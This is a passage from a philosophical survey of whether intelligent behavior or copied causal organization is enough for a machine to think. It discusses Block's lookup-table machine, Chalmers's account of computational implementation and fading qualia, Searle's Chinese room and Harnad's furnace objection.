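On Choi's definition, a system *memorizes* a subject if its description must grow with the number of answers it can give, and *knows* the subject if a fixed description yields more and more answers without limit. This partly supplies the account of "richness" that Block could not give. But it also implies that a circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length does not know addition, because longer numbers would need a larger circuit. This is awkward, since the circuit may carry digits from column to column much as a person does.

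### Whether the machine's behavior gives it away

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami claims that the machine's linguistic behavior shows that it lacks intelligence. He therefore thinks Block's example supports a version of behaviorism, and he cites Wittgenstein's remark that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

A sensible person might have typed the same sentences, but her linguistic behavior extends beyond one hour of typing. Aunt Bertha might telephone her nephew afterward to tell him about the strange questions. If the same judge came back the next day and began in the same way, she would point out the repetition, whereas the tree would start again from the top. A definition that covered this wider behavior could exclude Block's typing machine without mentioning its internal workings.

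It would not exclude his robot, which could make the telephone call and recognize the judge. A defender of Ben-Yami's position must either find a fault in behavior that matches a person's in every situation or accept that the robot is intelligent. Repetition is a poor sign of a lookup table in any case, because, as McDermott observes, any physical system would repeat itself if restored to its original state.

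### What a table-lookup program would require

McDermott suspects that people who dismiss Block's machine picture something much smaller, such as a chatbot with a longer list of tricks. He insists that the program must list everything. In his example, the judge gives the name Pradeep and warns that he will ask about it later. The full tree needs one set of branches for Pradeep, another for Fred, another for Michio and so on, all identical except where the name comes up. A programmer would naturally take a shortcut, keeping the name in a register and writing the branches once.

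McDermott argues that a few such devices would barely reduce a number like 10^18,350. To make the program small enough to build, the programmers would have to work out how to represent knowledge and how people follow a topic, which are unsolved research problems. Each shortcut also adds something that Block's machine lacked. For example, if someone changes the name in the register, every later use of the name changes too.

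McDermott's conversion of a working model of Aunt Bertha into a table has the opposite effect. The original model stores her husband's name, Herb, in one place and consults it whenever the subject arises. In the table, "Herb" appears in a huge number of separate branches, and the single stored fact is gone. The belief remains only as an enormous list of what the program would say in various circumstances. Behaviorists had hoped to analyze beliefs as lists of this kind, but nobody could complete one for a person. McDermott points out that the time limit makes this list finite, so the analysis succeeds here.

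McDermott also argues from the tree diagram that a program with a tree of this kind is not necessarily trivial. Any computer that runs for an hour without returning to an earlier state follows one path through a tree of possible states, even if it is running an accurate model of a mind. The same diagram can therefore describe both a thinking program and a mere list. A distinct label for each of 10^18,350 positions takes only about 61,000 bits, less than 8 kilobytes, and those bits might record a place in a list or encode what Aunt Bertha believes about the judge. But this argument also helps Block, because one must look at how the machine gets from each state to the next to find out which kind of program it is running.

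David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compared the machine to a person who can find square roots only in a table, and who therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott also objects to this comparison, because nobody in the machine looks anything up. A program converted from the model of Aunt Bertha into a table may remember that the judge set it three sums, in the sense that it can tell him so, but it never remembers looking up its answers, just as people don't remember signals passing between parts of their brains. This defeats the comparison, but it does not show that the finished table still has the model's beliefs, which Block would deny.

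### Behavior as evidence

The constitutive claim fails against Block's machine. Dennett and Shieber save the definition only by adding a condition on what happens inside the machine, and McDermott's defense of the table depends on its having come from a program that already had the right states. The evidential claim holds up much better. The philosopher James Moor proposed in 1976 that passing Turing's test should count as good inductive evidence of thought, open to revision, and not as proof. Stalker replied that a better explanation for passing was that the machine was following a computational procedure. But this is a rival explanation only if no computational procedure could amount to thinking. A lookup table is a real rival, but Shieber's calculation rules it out for any machine that could exist, provided the judge can ask anything for a minute or so.

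A machine that cannot store a separate reply for every conversation must produce its replies from parts it uses in many conversations. Sustained sensible talk on any subject is therefore strong evidence that the machine is not a lookup table, but much weaker evidence of how it is organized. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument and allows that some other argument against the test might succeed.

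Block had imagined a computer that begins with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body and calculates how they will move, including the particles in your fingers as you type. It would reply exactly as you would. It would not need an exponentially large table, since it could go on for a decade by solving the same equations repeatedly. Block thought this computer was "arguably" not intelligent, because it would be calculating the paths of particles to mimic your thinking. He said the same of a computer that worked from a theory of your psychology, though he told Shieber in 2002 that this second claim went too far. Talking to either computer for longer would not help decide whether it was intelligent, because it would only say what you would have said.

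## The view that copying the organization copies the reasoning

Chalmers would look inside Block's particle-calculating computer to decide whether it thinks, since conversation cannot settle the question. He agrees with Block that right answers are not enough, and adds that two systems in different mental states can be disposed to behave alike. He therefore calls Turing's test "a weak foundation" for artificial intelligence and relies on organization instead. He argues that if a system's parts interact in the same pattern as a reasoner's parts, the system reasons too, whatever its parts are made of.

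This view needs an account of when two systems have the same organization. The obvious account is too broad, because it implies that even a rock can have the same organization as a computer.

### What it takes to implement a computation

A computation, in the mathematical sense, is an abstract list of states with rules for getting from one to the next. A physical object *implements* the computation when the causes and effects inside the object mirror those rules.

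The simplest case is a *finite-state automaton*, an abstract machine whose whole internal condition at any time is a single unstructured state. Suppose such a machine has two states, A and B, and one input, a push, which switches it from one to the other. A retractable pen implements this automaton. If we pair "point in" with A and "point out" with B, every push switches the pen between them in the same way. A lamp with a push button implements the same automaton.

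Most automata also produce outputs. Their rules have the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), meaning that state S with input I leads to state S′ and output O′. For Chalmers, a physical system implements the automaton if some mapping *f* from the system's internal states, inputs and outputs to the automaton's satisfies the following condition for every rule. Whenever the system is in a state *s* and receives an input *i* such that *f*(*s*) = S and *f*(*i*) = I, this must reliably cause it to enter a state *s*′ with *f*(*s*′) = S′ and produce an output *o*′ with *f*(*o*′) = O′.

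The word "reliably" is there because Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton that takes no inputs. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof. Radiation and gravity affect a rock constantly, so it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. From 12:00 to 12:07, we can label its conditions in successive minutes *s*1 to *s*7. For an automaton that alternates between A and B, we can then count *s*1, *s*3, *s*5 and *s*7 as A, and *s*2, *s*4 and *s*6 as B. The rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does.

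Chalmers objects that the rock only happened to pass through the right states. In slightly different weather, it might have gone from a condition that counts as A to one that counts as neither A nor B. An implementation must follow the rules reliably, including for states that never come up. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, makes this point about addition. A machine that correctly answers every sum people happen to give it is an adder only if it would also have answered the others correctly. Similarly, Chalmers denies that a videotape of his life would be a cognitive system because, although it might go through the same sequence of states as he did, it could not have gone through any other.

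### Replicating a property and only simulating it

A system's *causal topology* is the pattern of interaction among its parts, regardless of what the parts are made of and how the connections between them work. Chalmers calls a property an *organizational invariant* if a system keeps it under every change that preserves this pattern. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, replacing a small part with another that does the same job, and replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one.

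Few properties survive every change that preserves causal topology. An airplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as one in the air, but it isn't flying. If someone gradually replaced a stomach with metal parts that kept the same causal pattern, digestion would eventually stop because the parts would no longer break down food. A tube of toothpaste filled with peanut butter is no longer a tube of toothpaste, even if its organization is preserved.

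Chalmers argues that a computer model that shares the causal topology of the system it models *replicates* every property that is an organizational invariant and only *simulates* the rest. He uses this distinction to answer the common objection that we have no more reason to expect a model of a mind to be a mind than to expect a model of a hurricane to be a hurricane. Being a hurricane requires wind and air, so a computer model only simulates one. Multiplying two numbers seems to be different. A machine that copied the organization of a child's long multiplication, with a place for each digit and each carry, would be multiplying, even if it were made of brass.

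The test requires a system to emulate the organization of reasoning. A multiplication table gives the same answers as a child who multiplies, but it does not share her causal topology, the pattern of causal interactions among her parts. The test therefore gives us no reason to think the table has any of her mental properties.

Chalmers makes an exception for properties that depend partly on a person's surroundings. The traveler knows that the last train leaves at ten. If the railway changes its timetable, she no longer knows this, although nothing in her brain has changed. A copy of her organization would have whatever her brain contributes to her knowledge, but whether it knew about the train would also depend on the timetable. Her inference that she must leave by half past nine would be the same either way.

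### Why reasoning passes the test

Chalmers gives separate arguments for two kinds of mental property. He calls belief, learning and perception *psychological* because we characterize them by what they do, and pain and the look of red *phenomenal* because we characterize them by how they feel.

For psychological properties he relies on the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis, who defined mental states by their causal roles. On this approach, a belief that the last train leaves at ten is a state that typically results from things like reading a timetable, combines with a wish to get home to make one leave on time, and changes when one hears of a new timetable. Its place in this network of causes and effects makes it that belief. Two systems with the same causal topology have the same network, so they have the same beliefs, apart from whatever depends on their surroundings.

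If reasoning is moving from premises to conclusions through intermediate states that affect one another, then a system that copies the causal roles of those states copies the reasoning. The argument depends almost entirely on this definition. If a state counts as a belief or an inference solely because of what it does, then it doesn't matter what the system is made of. An opponent therefore has to attack the definition, for instance by arguing that a premise must mean something and that causal roles cannot supply meaning.

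The argument also shows only that being a faithful copy of a reasoner is sufficient for reasoning, not which features of the reasoner's organization matter. Block's Martians behave as we do but process information differently, so they are not copies of us. To decide whether they reason, we would have to know which causal roles are essential to reasoning, and a system could share those roles while differing from us in many other ways.

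Defining phenomenal properties by causal role is much less plausible. Having a headache seems to be a matter of how one feels, not of what the feeling causes. Chalmers (1995) therefore argues from a thought experiment in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). Surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with silicon chips until none are left. Each chip responds to its neighbors exactly as the old neuron did, so the pattern of interaction stays the same throughout, and so does everything the man says and does. Chalmers then supposes, for the sake of argument, that the final system has no experience.

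His experience must then have stopped somewhere along the way. If it stopped all at once, replacing a single neuron ended it, and Chalmers thinks such a sudden break would be unlike anything else in nature. If it faded, then at some stage in between the man, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sat at a basketball game and exclaimed over the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing only tepid pink and murky brown. Joe would be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing, although nothing was wrong with his thinking. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience does not fade and the silicon man is as conscious as the original.

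In a second version, surgeons install a silicon circuit beside a working part of the brain, with a switch between them. If silicon gave a different experience, say blue instead of red, flipping the switch back and forth would make the man's experience alternate between the two colors. But he would notice nothing, since his organization stays the same and noticing is part of his organization. Chalmers offers both versions as arguments about what is plausible, not as proofs, and he grants that an opponent can reject the conclusion by accepting something implausible. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, objects that introspection could well miss a real change in experience, and Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, disputes the version with Joe.

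Even if both versions succeed, they do not show that a silicon copy reasons, because they start from the assumption that it does. Chalmers can describe Joe as a thoughtful, reasonable person whose inferences are as good as anyone's only because he already takes judging and inferring to be matters of organization. Someone who thinks that silicon cannot reason will say that Joe reasons less and less as the operation goes on, or that he only seems to reason.

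In John Searle's version of the operation, the patient finds himself going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could support this wish. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, when they supported no such thought, and Searle would hardly attribute the wish to the chips. This is a good reply if a belief or a wish must make some difference to how a system works. Anyone who denies that has rejected the causal-role argument and will first need to be persuaded of it.

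### Why the description must have parts

So far, "the same organization" has meant implementing the same automaton. Chalmers found this definition too weak when the automaton's states have no parts.

Chalmers objected that Putnam's rock might easily have done something else, but he then showed that an object needs little to meet this objection. It needs only a clock, which runs reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever it is set. Chalmers pairs the successive clock states with the successive states of the automaton. If some of the automaton's states never come up in this run, he assigns another dial setting to a run that starts from one of them, and repeats this until every state is covered. The object then obeys every rule reliably, including the rules for states it never enters. Sprevak remarks that putting a wristwatch inside the object provides both parts.

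Chalmers did not find this alarming, because an automaton without inputs is a poor model of a mind. It can only go through a fixed sequence of states until it repeats, while people act differently depending on what happens to them. But the same problem arises for automata with inputs and outputs.

Two automata each take in whole numbers. The first outputs zero whatever number it receives. The second works out whether the number is prime by trying every smaller divisor, one at a time, but it outputs zero at each step and zero at the end, whether or not the number is prime. The two look the same from outside, but only the second does a great deal of arithmetic, so one would expect a simple device that always outputs zero to implement the first and not the second.

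Chalmers proves that the simple device implements the prime-tester if it is given a dial and an *input memory*. An input memory is a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a tape recorder would. Any system with both parts implements every finite-state automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

The proof labels each state of the device with its dial setting and its recorded inputs, as in [1, *i*1, *i*2, *i*3]. With the dial at 1, we pair the empty record with the automaton's starting state, and every other possible record with the state the automaton would be in after those inputs. Suppose the automaton receives 7, followed by a blank at each step while it calculates. We pair the record "7" with the state "holding 7, about to divide by 2". After one blank the automaton has done that division, so we pair "7, blank" with "holding 7, about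 to divide by 3". If the automaton has states that no series of inputs leads to, we pair one of them with dial setting 2 and an empty record, and repeat the procedure from there until every state has a partner.

Many records may be paired with the same state of the automaton without causing a problem. Whichever record the device holds, the next input lengthens it, and we have already paired the longer record with the state that the automaton's rules lead to. This is also true for inputs that never arrive, so the device meets the requirement that the rock failed to meet. Its outputs match the automaton's because both machines always output zero.

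Whoever drew up the pairing did all the arithmetic, by working out what the prime-tester would be doing at each point, and the device did none. But the definition of implementation allows such a pairing.

Putnam had already drawn the consequence for *functionalism*, the view that having a mind is a matter of functional organization. Philosophers usually present functionalism as an improvement on behaviorism because it takes account of what goes on inside. If every system with the right inputs and outputs has the right organization, functionalism loses that advantage. Chalmers concedes that the result would be nearly as bad as Putnam said, since two people who behaved alike would have to be mentally alike, provided that each carried a video camera to record what happened and a dial in a pocket.

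Block's machine might also qualify. In the tree version, each position corresponds to one series of remarks by the judge, so the machine's position serves as an input memory. Chalmers hesitates only because the rules for what comes next must fail at the outermost positions of a finite tree, though he points out that human lives end too. An infinite lookup table would certainly qualify, and he finds it troubling that it might be as conscious as we are.

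He also reaches this result another way. Computer scientists have proved that any two finite-state automata with the same input-output behavior both implement some simpler automaton that shares that behavior. For the two machines that always output zero, this automaton has just one state. If any structure a system has beyond what it needs to produce its behavior is irrelevant to its mind, then two systems that behave alike have their minds in virtue of the same simple automaton, so their minds are alike. To avoid this conclusion, one must either give up the principle about irrelevant structure or stop describing minds as finite-state automata, and Chalmers does the latter.

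### Automata whose states have parts

The internal state of a *combinatorial-state automaton* is a list of parts, [S¹, S², ..., Sⁿ], that can vary separately and each take a limited number of values. A rule for each part determines its next value from the current values of all the parts and the inputs, though often only a few of these matter. The parts could be the squares of a chessboard, the cells of a spreadsheet or the neurons of a brain.

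To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a distinct region for each part, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require, for every combination of values. Chalmers's example is an automaton with 1,000 parts that can each take ten values, which gives 10^1000 combinations. The system must meet a condition for each combination, and Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary object meets them all at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000).

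Giving each combination of values a single label turns any finite combinatorial-state automaton into a finite-state automaton with the same behavior. The unstructured automaton would be much easier to implement, which is why the input memory no longer works.

We can describe the prime-tester as having three parts, one each for the number, the current divisor and the last remainder. Suppose it holds 7 and is about to divide by 3, so the next remainder will be 1. If someone replaces the 7 with a 9 from another run, the next remainder must be 0. The simple device needs a region for each part, so we give it three, each with its own record of the inputs. In the run on 7, all three records are "7, blank". If someone changes the first record to "9, blank", the remainder region's record still begins with 7. That region therefore goes on to the state we have paired with a remainder of 1, when the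 prime-tester's rule requires 0.

When parts combine, each must respond to what is in the others. The prime-tester's parts do, and a set of separate records does not.

### Adding with a carry and without one

Two machines small enough to follow by hand show the difference. Both add numbers from 0 to 3, written in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and they give the same answer for every pair of numbers. One is a table with a row for each of the 16 pairs. The other is a *serial adder*, which adds one column at a time from right to left, as a child does. It has a place for the carry and a place for each digit of the answer, and the last carry becomes the answer's leftmost digit.

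To add 1 + 1 (01 + 01 in binary), the adder starts with the right-hand digits. They add up to 2, so it writes 0 and sets the carry to 1. It then adds the left-hand digits, 0 and 0, to the carry, writes 1 and sets the carry to 0. The answer is 010, or 2. To add 1 + 0, it writes 1 and sets the carry to 0, and then writes 0. The answer is 001, or 1.

If we stop both runs after the right-hand column, the run of 1 + 1 has a carry of 1 and a written digit of 0, while the run of 1 + 0 has a carry of 0 and a written digit of 1. We then copy the carry from the first run into the second and change nothing else. When the second run resumes, the adder adds 0, 0 and the carry of 1 in the next column, and writes 1. The answer is 011, or 3.

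No ordinary sum would put the adder in this state, because a written 1 with a carry of 1 would mean that two binary digits had added up to 3. But the adder's rules still cover the case, so anyone who knew them could have predicted the answer. It would otherwise have been 1, and a carry out of the right-hand column adds 2, which makes 3.

A lookup table for addition has no carry to transfer from one sum to another. If we make it read the row for 1 + 1 when someone asks for 1 + 0, it gives 2. If we rewrite the row for 1 + 0, only that answer changes. Neither change combines part of one sum with part of another.

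We can still use the proof's method to find a carry in the table. If the table receives its digits a column at a time, it must keep a record of the right-hand pair until the left-hand pair arrives. We can count the record "1, 1" as "carry 1, written digit 0", "1, 0" and "0, 1" as "carry 0, written digit 1", and "0, 0" as "carry 0, written digit 0". If each of these combinations is a single unstructured state, the table goes through the same states as the adder on every sum. But its "carry" and its "written digit" are the same record under two descriptions. To change the carry to 1 when the sum is 1 + 0, we must change the record to "1, 1", which also changes the written digit to 0. The table then answers 2, whereas the adder answered 3 after the same change to its carry.

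Chalmers requires a distinct region for each part. He shows that without this condition, any system that implements the unstructured automaton also implements the structured one, because one can read all the parts off a single state.

The "richness" that Block found missing in his machine but could not describe may consist partly of having separate parts that combine. When McDermott unrolls a model of Aunt Bertha into a table, the conversion may preserve the finite-state automaton, but it destroys the separate parts. Chalmers's definition lets us say what the conversion removes without naming a step at which thinking stops, since a partly unrolled program has lost some of its parts and kept others.

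### What the definition still lets in and leaves out

The device with three records failed because its regions did not affect one another. Making every region record the contents of all three, along with the latest input, repairs it. Each region's state then shows exactly what came before, whatever anyone has swapped, so one can again construct a pairing that satisfies every rule.

But the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are 3^100 times as long, or about 5 × 10^47. With more parts, they grow faster. In a counterfeit of a brain with 10^11 neurons and a region for each, the records would grow by a factor of 10^11 at each step. After eight steps they would have grown by a factor of 10^88, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chalmers concludes that no such system could exist in practice, and probably none is physically possible.

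Shieber excluded Block's table on similar grounds. A defender of Block could reply, as Block did to the objection from size, that impossible machines still count against a definition. Chalmers takes this point seriously. He thinks the exploding system does not really implement the computation, so his definition must be incomplete. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each rule, whereas the exploding system has a jumble of different ones. He leaves the details for others to work out.

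The gap may not matter much for Chalmers's claim about consciousness. He explained in a 2011 note that he takes the right computation to be sufficient for a mind as a matter of natural law, and a system that the laws of nature exclude is not an exception to such a law. The gap matters more for the causal-role argument about reasoning, because that argument starts from a definition of what beliefs and inferences are.

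Frances Egan (2012) thinks these deviant cases do not threaten computational explanation in practice, because an explanation must consider how a computation is used when someone exercises a mental capacity. This works well for rocks, which exercise no capacity, but it helps less with the prime-tester, since nothing uses its results. Chalmers saw the same difficulty in a proposal to count only states that affect what a system does, since the real prime-tester's calculations don't affect its output either. Egan also argues that the models psychologists build typically do not satisfy Chalmers's notion of implementation, so it cannot be the foundation for their work that he intended.

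Sprevak objects that the definition leaves something out. Chalmers claims that any kind of computing machine can be redescribed as a combinatorial-state automaton. Take a Turing machine, an idealized computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. It separates the data on the tape from the states of the head, which control what happens to the data. The redescription puts the tape squares and the head's state into one long list. Sprevak doubts that this list preserves the machine's method (strong equivalence) as well as its results (weak equivalence). The objection is serious for Chalmers's claim to have described every kind of computation. It matters less for the claim that copies reason, because a physical copy that preserved every interaction between head and tape would keep their separate roles, whether or not the description mentioned them.

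Each part of a combinatorial-state automaton also has a limited number of possible values, while activity in the brain may vary continuously. Chalmers thinks this doesn't matter, because random noise in the brain would wash out the effects of very small differences. A copy that rounded off those differences might not say exactly what you would say on a given occasion, but it would say something you might have said if the noise had been slightly different. So an emulation can copy everything that matters about the brain's organization without perfectly imitating the person's behavior.

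Requiring a separate region for each part may be too strict for ordinary computers. Many use virtual memory, which moves data to wherever there is free space, so the number that represents a given neuron may change location from one moment to the next. Chalmers suggests first describing the hardware as implementing a more complicated automaton, which includes the pointers that record where everything is, and then showing mathematically how this automaton relates to the original.

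If that can be made to work, it applies to Block's particle-calculating computer. Suppose the computer stores a value for each particle in your body, and the values change one another as the particles do. Changing a value midway would then change what the computer typed, just as changing the corresponding particle would change what you typed. By Chalmers's test, the computer would share your causal topology in far more detail than reasoning needs. It would be thinking, and Block would be wrong to suspect that it only mimics your thinking.

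## The view that even a faithful copy only simulates

Other critics share Block's suspicion that the particle computer only mimics thinking. They hold that a computer that predicts what a reasoner will do next is no more reasoning than a computer that forecasts rain is raining. On this view, modeling the reasoner's internal workings more closely only improves the forecast, so copying the organization is not enough for reasoning either.

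### Working out what someone would think

Block described two more computers besides the one that tracks your particles. One stores the current state of every neuron in your brain and a neurological theory from the distant future. The other stores the current state of your psychological mechanisms and an equally advanced psychological theory. Each calculates how those states will change in response to what reaches your senses, and each could control a robot that behaves exactly as you would. He thought the laws of nature were more likely to allow these two computers than the particle computer. He suspected that all three would mimic you doing philosophy without doing any themselves.

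These computers lack the fault he found in his lookup table, since nobody thought of their replies in advance and their processing is complex. If they are also unintelligent, it must be for some other reason, and he came to doubt that unintelligent machines with perfect behavior share any interesting kind of processing. He said he lacked the space to argue the case properly, and sketched one argument about the psychology computer.

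Someone asks you who your favorite philosopher is. You think for a moment and say "Heraclitus". When your robot double hears the same question, a device sends its computer a description of the sound. The computer uses a description of your psychology to deduce what you would say, and sends a description of the answer to a mechanism that makes the robot speak. Block then replaces the computer with a tiny, intelligent clerk who speaks only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, describing your psychological mechanisms. The clerk deduces that you would make the noise "Heraclitus" and has the robot's voice box make it, but he understands neither the question nor the answer.

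A detective can work out that a burglar will come back for the silver on Friday without planning to steal it herself. In the same way, the clerk's reasoning is about you, but it is his own. Block says that the robot seems to simulate your thoughts without thinking them, and he asks why it should have any thoughts if a computer does the clerk's job.

### Block's doubts about his own example

In a footnote, Block warned against trusting this reaction by itself. He had once described a robot whose "brain" was an army of people, each doing one small job in a program equivalent to a person's mind, and most readers will feel that such a crowd has no mind of its own. The philosopher William Lycan replied by asking readers to imagine shrinking to the size of a molecule and standing inside someone's sensory cortex. They would see molecules bouncing around them, and it would seem absurd that this motion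 was part of anyone's experience, though it would be. Block could avoid this objection by having one person do all the jobs, but he conceded that it showed how easily an example can manipulate our intuitions.

Many psychologists think that thought consists in manipulating symbols. Block also saw that the clerk example might count against every theory of this kind, since one can always imagine a person inside the system doing the manipulating. He did not want to reject all these theories. He held that some systems with people inside them manipulating symbols are intelligent, and that we may call the clerk's robot unintelligent because the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among ours.

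This is very close to Chalmers's test, and it makes the verdict depend on how the clerk works. Suppose the manual describes the traveler who must catch the last train at ten. The clerk might keep a card for each of her beliefs. If he changed the card for the length of the walk, the manual's rules would lead him to change the cards for her departure and then the speeches. The cards would affect one another as her beliefs do, with the clerk carrying the effects from card to card. Or he might have found a theorem that lets him get from the sound of a question to the sound of her answer without any step that corresponds to her belief about the walk.

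Block's description suggests the theorem when he says that the computer deduces the product of your thinking, and the cards when he says that it computes the changes of state in your mechanisms. If the clerk uses cards, the footnote gives no reason to deny that the robot thinks. That fits Block's later concession to Shieber about the psychology computer.

The footnote doesn't commit him to Chalmers's view, though. It gives a reason for denying intelligence to one system, but he never says that mirroring our causal relations would guarantee intelligence. Not every mismatch can count against a system, because his Martians process information differently from us and are still intelligent. He must mean a mismatch at some coarse grain, where Martians and humans are alike and the clerk's robot is different, but he does not say which grain.

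He also remained sympathetic to doubts about functionalism, which arise from systems whose states *do* have the same causal roles as ours. The footnote describes the intuition involved as one about qualia. So Block and Chalmers may largely agree about intelligence and still disagree about experience.

### Searle's argument from syntax to semantics

The philosopher John Searle drew the sweeping conclusion that Block wanted to avoid. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used as his example the story-reading programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues had written at Yale. Given a story about a man who was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it, although that isn't in the story. Giving this answer is a small piece of reasoning, or at least produces the output that such reasoning would.

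Searle imagines being locked in a room with a story, some background information and some questions, all in Chinese, which he cannot read. He also has rules in English that tell him which Chinese characters to hand back, and he can follow them just by recognizing the characters' shapes. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. He has done everything the computer does when it runs the program, so he concludes that the computer does not understand the story either.

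Searle argues that following formal rules is never enough for understanding, because a person could follow the rules without understanding anything. This goes further than Block's point that two systems can give the same answers by different methods. Symbols in a computer have, in Searle's phrase, "only a syntax but no semantics". If you type "2 plus 2 equals", the computer prints "4", but in his view it doesn't know that "4" means 4.

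Chalmers sets out a version of the argument that Searle published in 1984. Searle argued that programs are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for semantics, and minds have semantics, so running a program is not sufficient for having a mind. If reasoning requires premises that mean something, the argument also implies that running a program is not sufficient for reasoning.

Searle argues that even a faithful copy of the brain's organization would not understand. He replaces the room with water pipes whose connections each correspond to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. A man who knows no Chinese looks up which valves to open for each question, and after the right "firings" the answer comes out of the pipes. Searle thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He says the pipes are "simulating the wrong things about the brain", because they reproduce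 the pattern of its firings without its power to produce understanding.

Searle allows that beings made of different stuff from us, such as Martians, might think. He treats this as an empirical question, like whether some chemical other than chlorophyll could support photosynthesis. But he argues that anything that thinks must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and that no machine acquires those just by running a program. He compares thinking to lactation, since nobody expects to get milk by simulating lactation on a computer. He does not explain which of the brain's powers matter or how they produce meaning, so it is hard to check whether the water pipes in his example lack them.

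### The systems reply

The most common answer to the Chinese room is the *systems reply*. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle responds by having the man memorize everything and do the calculations in his head. The whole system is now inside the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system cannot understand Chinese either, since it is only a part of him.

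This last step is doubtful. A computer can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitated console can freeze while the computer carries on. So part of what the computer is doing can be in a condition that the computer itself is not in. Chalmers makes the same point about the man who memorizes a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a Chinese speaker. The man's head then contains two organized systems, and we should no more expect him to share the other system's thoughts than those of an ant that had crawled into his skull.

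Searle also complains that the systems reply begs the question. He argues that the only grounds for saying the system understands are that it runs a program and gives the right answers. By that standard a stomach might understand too, since one can describe digestion as processing information. This is a fair complaint against someone who relies only on right answers and some program or other, but Chalmers requires a particular organization, which a stomach lacks.

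Chalmers also gives a reason to think that the Chinese room has experiences. In his thought experiment, each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain is replaced by a demon that does the same work. One demon then takes over from two neighbors, and this continues until a single demon maintains the whole pattern using marks on paper. The marks affect one another through the demon, as the neurons did directly. Chalmers concludes that the experiences survive and belong to the whole system, not to the demon. But the argument assumes, like his argument about replacing neurons with chips, that judging is a matter of organization, and Searle would reject that assumption.

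### Programs and the machines that run them

Chalmers's more general reply is that Searle's argument confuses a program with its implementation. A program is an abstract text and is indeed only syntax. A computer running the program is a physical object in which voltages cause changes in one another, much as neurons do. Chalmers grants that syntax may not be enough for meaning but thinks that "the right kind of causation" is.

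Searle had anticipated something like this. He wrote that the only causal power a program gives a machine is the power to produce the program's next stage. The machine's other abilities are irrelevant, he argued, because the same program could run on hardware without them. He mentioned that Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA's author, had shown how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

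The two philosophers therefore agree that each stage in such a machine brings about the next in a certain pattern, and that the material makes no difference to the pattern. They disagree about whether a brain needs more than this pattern to mean something. Chalmers admits that how an implementation comes to have meaning is a substantial question, but points out that the same question arises for brains. If a brain state gets its meaning from its causes and effects, so does the corresponding state of a faithful copy.

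He finds it extremely plausible that brains work like this, but he doesn't prove it in his reply to Searle. The reply does show that "programs are syntactic" doesn't imply "nothing that runs a program can mean anything" without a further premise about what meaning requires. Searle supplies that premise mainly through his room example, so his case depends heavily on whether the systems reply works.

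Perhaps the room lacks a connection with the world. The traveler's belief is about a train partly because timetables and trains have affected her, whereas the man in the room has encountered only characters. Some of Searle's critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. He answered that they were conceding that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where, without his knowing it, some of the characters he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands back move the limbs. He still learns no Chinese, but the systems reply applies here too, since his failure to understand doesn't settle whether the robot understands. Chalmers can also grant that surroundings matter to meaning, as he does for knowledge.

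### Harnad's furnace

In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, an objection to Chalmers, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2012) agrees that a computer can model almost any causal system well enough to explain how it works. A model of a furnace might be accurate in every relevant respect, but it could heat only a simulated house. Harnad argues that thinking may be like heating, a *dynamical* property that depends on the physical process itself and not on the computation that describes it.

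Chalmers had already answered the objection about hurricanes and digestion by arguing that they are not organizational invariants. Harnad therefore questions what it means for a computer to share the "causal structure" of the thing it models. A computer simulating the solar system has the causal structure of circuits carrying out an algorithm, and nothing in it orbits anything. It mirrors the planets only *formally*, in that we can interpret its symbols as standing for them. In the same way, the equation *x*² + *y*² = *r*² defines a circle but is not round.

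The comparison with the equation leaves out how the numbers in a simulation affect one another. Changing the number for Jupiter's position alters the numbers for the other planets, whereas nothing in the equation changes anything else. The simulation therefore has some of the planets' organization, in Chalmers's sense, but no large masses in motion. Harnad is right that it doesn't orbit, because orbiting needs something that organization cannot supply, but whether reasoning does too remains an open question.

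Harnad thinks we overlook the possibility that a simulated brain would not think because thinking is invisible to everyone except the thinker. We can see that a simulated heart pumps no blood, but if a simulated brain did no thinking, nobody outside could tell. This explains how such a mistake might go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that anyone has made it. He argues that some dynamical property may be essential to thinking, though not necessarily one that is biological or peculiar to brains.

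Reasoning also differs from heating in a way that is visible from outside. A simulated furnace doesn't warm a real house, but if a simulated traveler receives a real timetable and concludes that she must leave by half past nine, a real traveler can act on that conclusion and catch the train. Harnad himself mentions that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976 to help prove the four-color theorem. The result is a real proof, not a simulated one, that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ.

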